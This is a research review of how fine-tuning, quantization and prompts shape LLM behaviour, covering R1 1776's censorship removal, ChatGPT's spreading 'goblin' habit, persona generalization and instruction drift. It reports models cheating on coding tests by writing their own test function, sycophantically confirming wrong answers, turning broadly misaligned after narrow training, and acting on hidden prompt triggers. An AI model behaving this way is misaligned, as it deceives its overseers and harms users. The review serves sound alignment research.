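Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, tried to train R1 to stop avoiding topics that China censors. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 of these topics, and the company built a multilingual classifier to detect text about them. The Decoder's *perplexity ai removes chinese censorship from deepseek r1* reports that the classifier picked out 40,000 prompts from real users. Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on curated questions and answers about these topics and released the result as R1 1776.

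Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This was a better measure than counting refusals, because R1 rarely refuses outright. Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 did as well as R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

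When Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, it gave no stock answers and no refusals. The accuracy of its answers is less certain. The team also got the original R1 to answer the same questions, and two judge models compared the two sets of answers. GPT-4.1 rated the original's answer more accurate in 58% of comparisons and o3 did so in 62.5%, so the original evidently contained a good deal of information about the subjects it avoided.

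### The refusals that came back

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for subjects a model avoids, including ones that nobody thought to put in a fixed set of test questions. The program gets a model to list subjects it might avoid, then tests each one with six requests. If the model declines at least half of them, the program counts the subject as refused and uses it to find others. A language model sorts the results into clusters of related topics.

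To check the method, the team ran it on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. The search found 30 of the 36 topics in that data according to the results table, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model directly which topics it must avoid found 28. But on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model, direct questioning missed the political topics that the search found.

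The researchers then searched for refused topics in a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, once at 16-bit precision and once after compressing the weights to 8 bits. The 8-bit model refused ten clusters of topics that the 16-bit model did not refuse at all, including Taiwan, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and refused, as the original R1 does.

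Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals through Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was serving customers the compressed model, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

The paper's abstract and introduction describe R1 1776 differently. In the abstract, the researchers call the 70-billion-weight model "robust to censorship" and attribute the refusals to its compressed version. In the introduction, they report finding "a substantial body of refusals" in the model and don't mention compression. The detailed results support the abstract. However, these results list only the refused topics, not refusal rates, so they don't show how often the compressed model refused a typical political question.

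Two of these findings are hard to reconcile with those in *R1dacted*. First, Naseh's team found no avoidance through the same API, possibly because they tested it after the fix. Second, DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-weight model avoided 0.15% of questions in one study but refused a wide range of political topics in the other. A program that searches for refusals will find more of them than a fixed list of questions does, but that effect seems too small to explain the whole gap. Differences in how the two teams formatted their prompts may have contributed.

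### Why rounding might undo training

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ).

Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so the step between values is about 16 times as large at 4 bits over the same range.

If the rounding step were 0.01, for example, and fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.031 to 0.033, both values would round to 0.03 and the change would disappear. This is the usual explanation for why quantization undoes some training. Researchers first developed it for "unlearning", which means training a model to forget particular text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that 4-bit models recovered much of the forgotten material, while 8-bit models behaved much like the uncompressed ones.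 *QUAIL* (2026) reports that unlearning changed weights by about 0.00003 on average, compared with a step of 0.017 at 8 bits and 0.27 at 4 bits. After rounding, about 99% of weights at 8 bits and nearly all at 4 bits had the same value as before unlearning.

The explanation is incomplete, because rounding doesn't always erase small changes. If fine-tuning raises another weight from 0.034 to 0.036, the rounded value goes from 0.03 to 0.04, a change of 0.01 instead of 0.002. When weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a shift of 0.002 carries one weight in five across a boundary, and each of those changes by five times the original shift. Rounding therefore preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise.

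*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) offers a reason this protection can fail. An audit of seven public unlearning codebases found two that by default store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 during training, one of them when it runs on a single graphics card. The format has so few digits that a weight often rounds back to its old value after a small training step, and 83% to 95% of the trained weights never change. The remaining changes are concentrated near zero, where some 4-bit methods erase them.

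The effect of quantization also depends on how the quantizer distributes its errors. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences from a model told to like pandas. At 16 bits, it named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences. Storing the model at 8 bits changed this rate little. At 4 bits, one common method raised it to about 64% and another lowered it to about 29%, although their rounding errors were almost the same size and both kept more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning. Models that had learned the same preference from text openly praising pandas stayed between 50% and 53% under both 4-bit methods.

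None of this fully explains R1 1776. Explicit training made a preference stable in the panda experiment, and unlearning mostly holds at 8 bits, but R1 1776 was trained explicitly and its refusals still returned at 8 bits. In a forum discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, contributors guessed that the retraining had made changes smaller than the rounding step. One added that DeepSeek had originally trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so compression might partly return the weights to their old values. That explanation could apply to the full-size model, but Rager's team found the refusals in a version based on Meta's Llama. Comparing that version's weights before and after Perplexity's training, at both precisions, would be a direct test.

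### Prompts, examples and training on the same questions

Perplexity trained R1 on the censored subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether encouraging honesty in general would also work, comparing several methods on the same 90 questions. The main models were Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers left out DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-weight model because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. That finding fits the low rate in *R1dacted* better than the many refusals in the automated search.

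The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and set aside ten of those for tuning the methods. Refusals got a middling accuracy score, so the selection favoured questions that drew false answers. The baseline figures therefore come from unusually hard questions and don't measure Qwen's general honesty about China.

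Each model answered every question ten times under each method. The system prompt told the larger model to be completely honest and the smaller model to act as a neutral encyclopedia. The worked examples were 16 general factual questions that the model had answered correctly. For fine-tuning, the team used conversations in which an assistant honestly assesses its previous answer. None of this material concerned the censored subjects.

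Gemini 3 Flash graded each reply from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and checked it against a list of established facts. In the table, a reply is false if it contradicts at least one of those facts.

| Model | Method | Honesty score | False replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 42.8 | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| | Honesty system prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| | 16 examples in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 4.6% |
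| | Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Baseline | 17.2 | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| | Honesty system prompt | 19.8 | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| | 16 examples in the prompt | 25.8 | 48.4% | 13.1% |
| | Honesty fine-tuning | 40.2 | 37.0% | 0.9% |

Casademunt and colleagues count the examples and the fine-tuning among the most reliable methods they tried, but each worked much better in one model than in the other. The examples were best for Qwen3-32B, where fine-tuning did no better than a two-line instruction. In the smaller model, fine-tuning more than doubled the honesty score. The system prompt led that model to give fewer false replies but also doubled its refusals, so the score hardly changed.

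The fine-tuning also shows how much the smaller model had been withholding. Over ten replies to each question, the original model correctly stated 26% of the established facts, while the fine-tuned model stated 73%, even though it can't have learned those facts from the honesty data.

Honesty may not be the main reason either method worked. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also raised Qwen3-32B's score considerably, and using more than 16 factual examples lowered it again. The researchers suggest that the censorship training is less effective once a conversation has several turns. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the general instruction data that weakened refusals of harmful requests in the experiments by Qi's team, also made the models more truthful about China. This benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by a DeepSeek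 model, so further training was not enough by itself and the source of the text mattered.

The 16 examples also helped much larger models. In a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, they raised the honesty score from 15.3 to 76.9 and cut false replies from 37.6% to 13.1%. In Qwen3.5-397B, the score rose from 27.1 to 50.5, but 31.0% of replies were still false. No method in the study removed every false answer. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to censorship, because GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model that supplied the list of facts, contradicted those facts in 3.9% of its replies.

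### Fewer refusals and more steering

Qwen3-32B gave false replies nearly six times as often as it refused. García-Ferrero's team had likewise found that Chinese models evade political questions more often than they refuse them. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that this happens because recognising a sensitive subject is separate from responding to it. Training can "route" the same subject to a refusal, an official narrative or a factual answer.

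The evidence for separate recognition comes from classifiers that read a model's internal signals. In eight models, a classifier trained on some sensitive subjects recognised questions about a sensitive subject it had not been trained on, with 94% to 100% accuracy at the best layer. Accuracy was 99% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, about as high as for the Chinese models. Frank then suppressed the signal in four models, and the political refusals stopped. Three of the models gave mostly or partly accurate answers, so the facts had been available to them even when they refused. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, replaced Tiananmen with events such as Pearl Harbor.

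If training determines how a model responds to a political topic, a developer can reduce refusals without making the model more open. Frank asked three generations of Qwen 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. A judge model scored each answer that wasn't a refusal from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average steering score |
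|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The 2026 models would look like the most open of the four if judged by refusal rate alone, but their answers were the most heavily steered. They scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in 1970, so they weren't simply bad at history.

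The table gives only modest support for the shift from refusal to steering that Frank describes. Refusals rose before they fell, and steering was already close to the maximum in 2024. A single changed reply moves the refusal rate by about six percentage points. Frank's broader survey of 46 models shows that small samples can mislead. With eight questions, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones, but with 32 the gap shrank to nine.

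The steering scores also depend on a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that probably overcounts steering. In a separate set of 96 replies, it labelled 43 as politically evasive, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14 of those. Human reviewers did confirm the basic pattern in an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. None of the 32 replies they read in Chinese was a refusal, but 94% used official framing. GLM-4-9B, from another Chinese company, refused 12% of the same questions and answered 88% accurately, so a test that counted only refusals would have ranked Qwen as more open.

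## ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality and behaviour that spreads beyond its prompt

Perplexity removed R1's political refusals on purpose, and some of them came back. OpenAI, by contrast, accidentally taught ChatGPT to mention goblins under one system prompt, and the habit appeared in conversations that didn't use that prompt. The habit was harmless, but OpenAI traced it in unusual detail, and experiments on more serious behaviour help explain how it could spread.

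### Goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

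GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI traced most of it to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy used a system prompt that described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt's request for playful language explains part of the difference, but reinforcement learning explains more of it. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for responses that suited the Nerdy personality. Staff compared responses to the same task with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward gave higher scores to the ones with creature words.

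The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in responses with the prompt and by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. This is roughly what would happen if the effects of prompt and training added in log-odds, because tripling any low rate adds about 1.1 to its log-odds. As an invented example, suppose training raised the share of responses mentioning goblins from 2% to 6% with the Nerdy prompt. The same shift in log-odds would raise a share of 0.02% without the prompt to about 0.06%. A small test would miss that increase, but ChatGPT has so many users that some might notice it.

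OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the reward, so its evidence for the cause is circumstantial, though fairly convincing.

### Why retiring the personality was not enough

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The goblin habit probably spread beyond the Nerdy prompt because OpenAI reuses text its models have written. Developers can save responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The Nerdy reward favoured responses that mentioned goblins, so more of the saved examples mentioned them. Training on those examples made the model more likely to mention goblins, and its later responses could be reused in the same way. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many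 examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused examples kept the Nerdy prompt. Any examples without it would have directly taught the model to mention goblins by default.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the model's references to goblins when they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions, which was quicker than training the model again. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the published instructions forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI also gave users a command that starts Codex without the ban, which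 suggests that the prompt suppressed the habit without removing it from the model. xAI had similarly used a prompt to suppress Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions.

The goblin case shows that the effects of a reward can spread even when it is given only under one prompt, and that text produced under a special prompt can pass habits on to later models. It doesn't show that rewarding explicit sexual writing under an adult-fiction prompt would make a model write it elsewhere. Mentioning goblins is a habit of wording that nobody had trained ChatGPT to avoid, whereas a model's training to refuse explicit requests might limit a similar spread. A change in which requests a model answers would also be harder to find than an odd word, which anyone can search for.

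### Measuring the spread

Zhao and colleagues, who developed the persona hierarchy model, ran a controlled study based on the goblin case. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) and cheating on coding tests. They trained a separate copy of each model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, which described characters such as a merchant, an angel and a helpful assistant, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models.

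Each model then faced test requests under its own training prompt and under other prompts. If B(s; t) is the rate of a behaviour under prompt s in a model trained under prompt t, the narrowness of the training is

Δ(t) = B(t; t) − the average of B(s; t) over the other prompts s.

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. Narrowness is near zero when the behaviour is about as common under other prompts as under the training prompt, and high when it appears mostly under the training prompt. Qwen trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of responses with that prompt and 39.4% with others, so its narrowness was 56.0 − 39.4 = 16.6 percentage points.

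Zhao's team explains such differences with a default persona that influences the model under every prompt. If the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, training changes the default, so the behaviour spreads widely. If it evokes a very different character, training mainly changes how the model plays that character.

To test this, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default before any fine-tuning. They ran the model on 10,000 web texts with the prompt, averaged its internal signals at the last input token, and compared the result with the average without a system prompt. Behaviours tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when that prompt moved the model farther, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Zhao and colleagues caution that the strength of this relationship varied between behaviours and that it may not be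 linear. Distance can help rank training prompts by how well they are likely to contain a behaviour, but it can't predict how common the behaviour will be outside the training prompt. The study used only fixed system prompts, whereas in practice a document or several turns of conversation can set the context.

A correlation might also arise because unusual prompts are easier for models to recognise. The team therefore brought one prompt closer to the default by training a model to respond under a playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it the other behaviours under that prompt. Adding the first step reduced narrowness from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy and from 18.5 to −0.1 for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

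The playful-mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which makes it the closest small-scale match to the ChatGPT case. Its narrowness of 61.9 is surprising because it means that goblin mentions hardly spread to other prompts. One reason for the apparent conflict is that narrowness is a difference between percentages, so a rise from 0.02% to 0.06% under other prompts barely changes it. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 were also narrow by this measure, since they were 78 times as common under Nerdy.

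A model's earlier training may also affect how far a behaviour spreads. A model first trained to mention goblins without a system prompt did so in 46.4% of responses under the prompts used to measure spread. Further goblin training under a persona prompt raised that figure to 68.0%. In models that skipped the first stage, the same persona training produced goblins in only 0.4% of responses under other prompts. If reused examples had already put goblins into ChatGPT's default behaviour, later training under Nerdy could have spread them much further than in a model without that earlier training.

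### Keeping the default in place

Persona-preserving regularization tries to stop the spread by penalising changes to the model's default behaviour. With t as the training prompt, d as the default (no system prompt), p₀ as the original model and p_θ as the model in training, the loss for a request x and example response y is

L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | t, x) + KL(p₀(· | d, x) ‖ p_θ(· | d, x)).

The first term trains the model to show the behaviour under the training prompt. The second, a KL penalty, keeps responses without a prompt close to the original ones. It does not directly limit what the model learns under the training prompt. SaRFT, the method for safer role-play training, also used a KL penalty, but applied it to risky lines of the character's own dialogue.

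The table shows results for models trained under "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model | Behaviour | Penalty | Rate under training prompt | Rate under other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Goblins | no | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
| | | yes | 61.0% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| | Cheating | no | 69.0% | 69.5% | −0.5 |
| | | yes | 74.2% | 10.7% | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goblins | no | 60.1% | 50.5% | 9.6 |
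| | | yes | 64.0% | 6.1% | 57.9 |
| | Cheating | no | 87.9% | 87.1% | 0.8 |
| | | yes | 86.7% | 24.5% | 62.2 |

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it also reduced goblins and cheating under many system prompts. This is good evidence that those prompts share something with the default.

The method worked even better in reinforcement learning. Zhao's team trained Qwen on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. After ordinary training under a plain programmer prompt, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems with that prompt and on 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to cheat, so the instruction had no visible effect. After training with the penalty, it cheated on at most 0.2% of problems under any of the four prompts tested. It solved 44.2% of problems with the programmer prompt, compared with 45.4% after ordinary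 training and 38.0% before training.

The cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, and that the penalty made it less likely to try cheating. None of the four behaviours in the study involved answering requests that the model would normally refuse, so it is unclear whether the method could confine content such as graphic violence to a fiction-writing prompt.

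### Narrow training and wider misconduct

In those experiments, the behaviour that spread was the one in the training data. In emergent misalignment, a stranger effect, narrow training leads to other kinds of misconduct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as a real change in behaviour in which fine-tuning increases misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the subject of the training, and the content of that behaviour is also outside the subject.

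Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training a chat model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that nobody had requested. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better reflects how common the problem was.

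Most of the misconduct disappeared when users in the training data asked for the same flawed code for a security course. The model apparently learned from what the code implied about its author. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on a model's internal signals. Removing a persona-related component of those signals throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the component to a model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

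Emergent misalignment isn't inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training earlier avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The quick recovery that earlier studies had reported with a little good data largely disappeared once Rao's team controlled for response length.

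A misalignment rate is also a poor substitute for a refusal rate, because a model that voices malicious opinions may still decline to help with a crime. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that two models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways.

### Inoculation prompting

The security-course result helps explain inoculation prompting, in which developers prompt a model to show an unwanted trait during training, then leave out that prompt when people use the model.

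Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, but still often in capitals.

Tan's team thinks the instruction works by making the trait less surprising to the model. Supervised training changes a model little where it already expects the correct token. In a made-up example, a model has a 1% chance of starting an answer in Spanish without the instruction and a 95% chance with it. Training with the instruction therefore pushes the model much less towards speaking Spanish in general. The capital letters are still unexpected, so the model learns them as before.

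A prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each one. Prompts that didn't describe the unwanted trait didn't work. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the prompts that bring out a trait most strongly before training also suppress it best afterwards. This could be a problem for restricted content, since some prompts in the *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) experiments often failed to bring out bad advice, perhaps because the model refused.

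Inoculation depends on a trait staying tied to its training prompt, but ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. That prompt asked for playfulness and never mentioned creatures, so on Tan's account the model still had to learn to bring them up. Asking for goblins in the training prompt might have kept more of the mentions tied to it, but OpenAI doesn't report trying this.

Inoculation has had mixed results. It did comparatively well against jailbreaks in Vennemeyer's experiments with long training on mathematics. But in Zhao's programming experiment, the inoculated model still cheated on 23.3% of problems without a system prompt and 45.1% with a generic helpful one, and it lost most of the improvement in accuracy.

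Inoculated models can also behave well in an ordinary test and badly under another prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the flawed code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. These models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one with an instruction to seek the truth. They did so especially often under a prompt with instructions to "tell it like it is" and reflect the tone of the post. Those phrases closely match the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025. The phrases did not cause misalignment in GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning. This fits the view that Grok's training contributed to its behaviour, although nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok had a comparable weakness.

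In another test, Dubiński's team used data that had led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of its responses to requests in a particular format. They inoculated the data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the instruction again. They did so at substantial rates even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models seem to have responded more to the prompt's wording than to its meaning.

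Diluting bad data has a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code. A developer therefore needs to test a model with prompts that resemble each part of its training data.

Training the model on text it wrote itself reduced misalignment somewhat. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after this training, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's text. The misalignment disappeared under prompts with similar or opposite wording.

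In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid accidental triggers by inventing a new token. Before fine-tuning, they trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave when this token is present. They then put the token in the prompts during training on risky advice. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts increased misalignment even without the token.

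### Characters who resemble the assistant

A model can also pick up behaviour from fictional characters it learns to write. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human advisers. In 100 of them, someone insulted a helpful adviser, who then gave subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model did the same in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, but never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

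The researchers then tested which characters influence the assistant most. They trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories about helpful and dismissive advisers, and gave each kind its own odd response to being told not to do something. For example, a helpful adviser might start talking about bees and a dismissive one about crows. After training, the assistant showed the helpful adviser's quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive adviser's quirk became the more common one, so the model had learned both quirks and the prompt influenced which one appeared.

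This agrees with Zhao's results. Behaviour spread more when the training prompt evoked something close to the default persona, and the assistant learned more from characters who resembled it. Less obvious similarities also mattered. GPT-4.1 adopted characters' quirks at a rate of 49.6% when they had mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities, compared with 21.7% when otherwise identical characters had them from other universities.

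A difference in training may explain why the story results seem to conflict with the role-play experiments, in which villains such as Freddy Krueger weakened refusals more than kinder characters did. In role-play fine-tuning, the villain's lines are the model's own replies to users, while in a story they belong to one of several people the model is describing. A developer who wants a model to write convincing villains might therefore do less damage with stories than with role-play dialogue. But no one has compared the two on refusals, and the story researchers found much weaker effects in an untuned base model when they mixed the stories with ordinary text.

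### Predicting what will spread

How strongly a model learns a behaviour is a good guide to how far the behaviour will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

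where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do. The same line fitted most models reasonably well. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the LoRA matrices mostly moved a model along the line, so those settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first place.

Training only the later layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice. For models trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 with only the last three. For illustration, if α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 36% of the time with the steeper slope and 26% with the flatter one. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers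 the researchers trained.

The traits that change together are harder to guess. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used system prompts, example exchanges, SFT and reinforcement learning to increase 24 traits one at a time in three models, and measured how the other traits changed. Prompts changed unrelated traits too. With every method, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the intended one.

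Some of these side effects changed what the models would engage with. Fine-tuning the three models to be more cooperative made all of them comply more with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. Training a chatbot to be more cooperative could therefore weaken its refusals, even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

Using a system prompt to ask for a trait gives a rough preview of the side effects of fine-tuning for it, so a developer could try the prompt first and look for unwelcome changes. The side effects of the two methods had a correlation of 0.58. Results from fine-tuning other models were a better guide, with a correlation of 0.71. Example exchanges in the prompt were a poor guide for the one chat model tested that way, at 0.16. Claude Opus 5.5 also tried to forecast the side effects from descriptions of the traits, and its best forecasts reached a correlation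 of only about 0.35. Hunter's team ran each combination only once, so individual effects may partly reflect chance.

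## How each change holds up in long conversations and under later training

Prompted behaviour often weakens within a few turns, but repeating the instruction restores much of it. A model's trained default persona also shifts in some kinds of conversation, and later training can erode it. Most research measures whether a model keeps a manner or trait, and much less measures which requests it will answer.

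### How instructions fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored the reply from 0 to 1 for how well it followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less as the rounds went on and gradually adopted the other copy's. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Both models are now old, but researchers still cite the paper's explanation of the drift.

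That explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it writes. For each new token, the model takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, and the weights add up to 1. If α(t, i) is the weight on token i when the model has read t tokens, the system prompt's share of attention is

π(t) = Σ α(t, i), summed over the tokens of the system prompt.

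Li and colleagues found that the prompt's share of attention in LLaMA2-7B stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If every token had equal weight, the share would instead fall gradually as the text grew, and a 200-token prompt would get half the attention in a text of 400 tokens and a twentieth in a text of 4,000. Li and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that a model's own words keep its internal states within a narrow range, while another speaker's words can widen that range and leave the prompt with less influence.

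The evidence for this is thin. The main measurements come from one of many attention components in a smaller model than the one that drifted. They show that attention and obedience both decline, but the researchers present the causal link between them as a hypothesis.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence between the test model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the reference for keeping to the goal. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage eight times under fixed rules, such as three bullet points and an academic tone, while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. The divergence rose and fell but didn't steadily grow.

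To estimate the level at which it settled, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t).

The expected change is zero when D = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4.

Dongre's team treats a negative b as evidence of a force that pulls the model back towards its usual level, but b would be negative even without such a force. If each D(t) were an independent random draw around a fixed average μ, the expected change would be μ − D(t), so b would be −1. The fitted values for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B were close to that, at −0.96 and −1.05. Random variation around a slow upward trend can also produce a negative b, and eight turns are too few to rule out such a trend.

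Reminders of the rules lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B to 17.6. However, the fitted slope b was then −2.44, which predicts swings that grow by 44% each turn, so the model would not settle. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The results were clearer in a more realistic task where the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12% in three models, and a judge model rated the replies as closer to the customer's goal.

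In a longer experiment, Leins, Haase and colleagues (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, 2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the ADHD symptoms in the latest messages on a scale from 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns and was still falling at the end.

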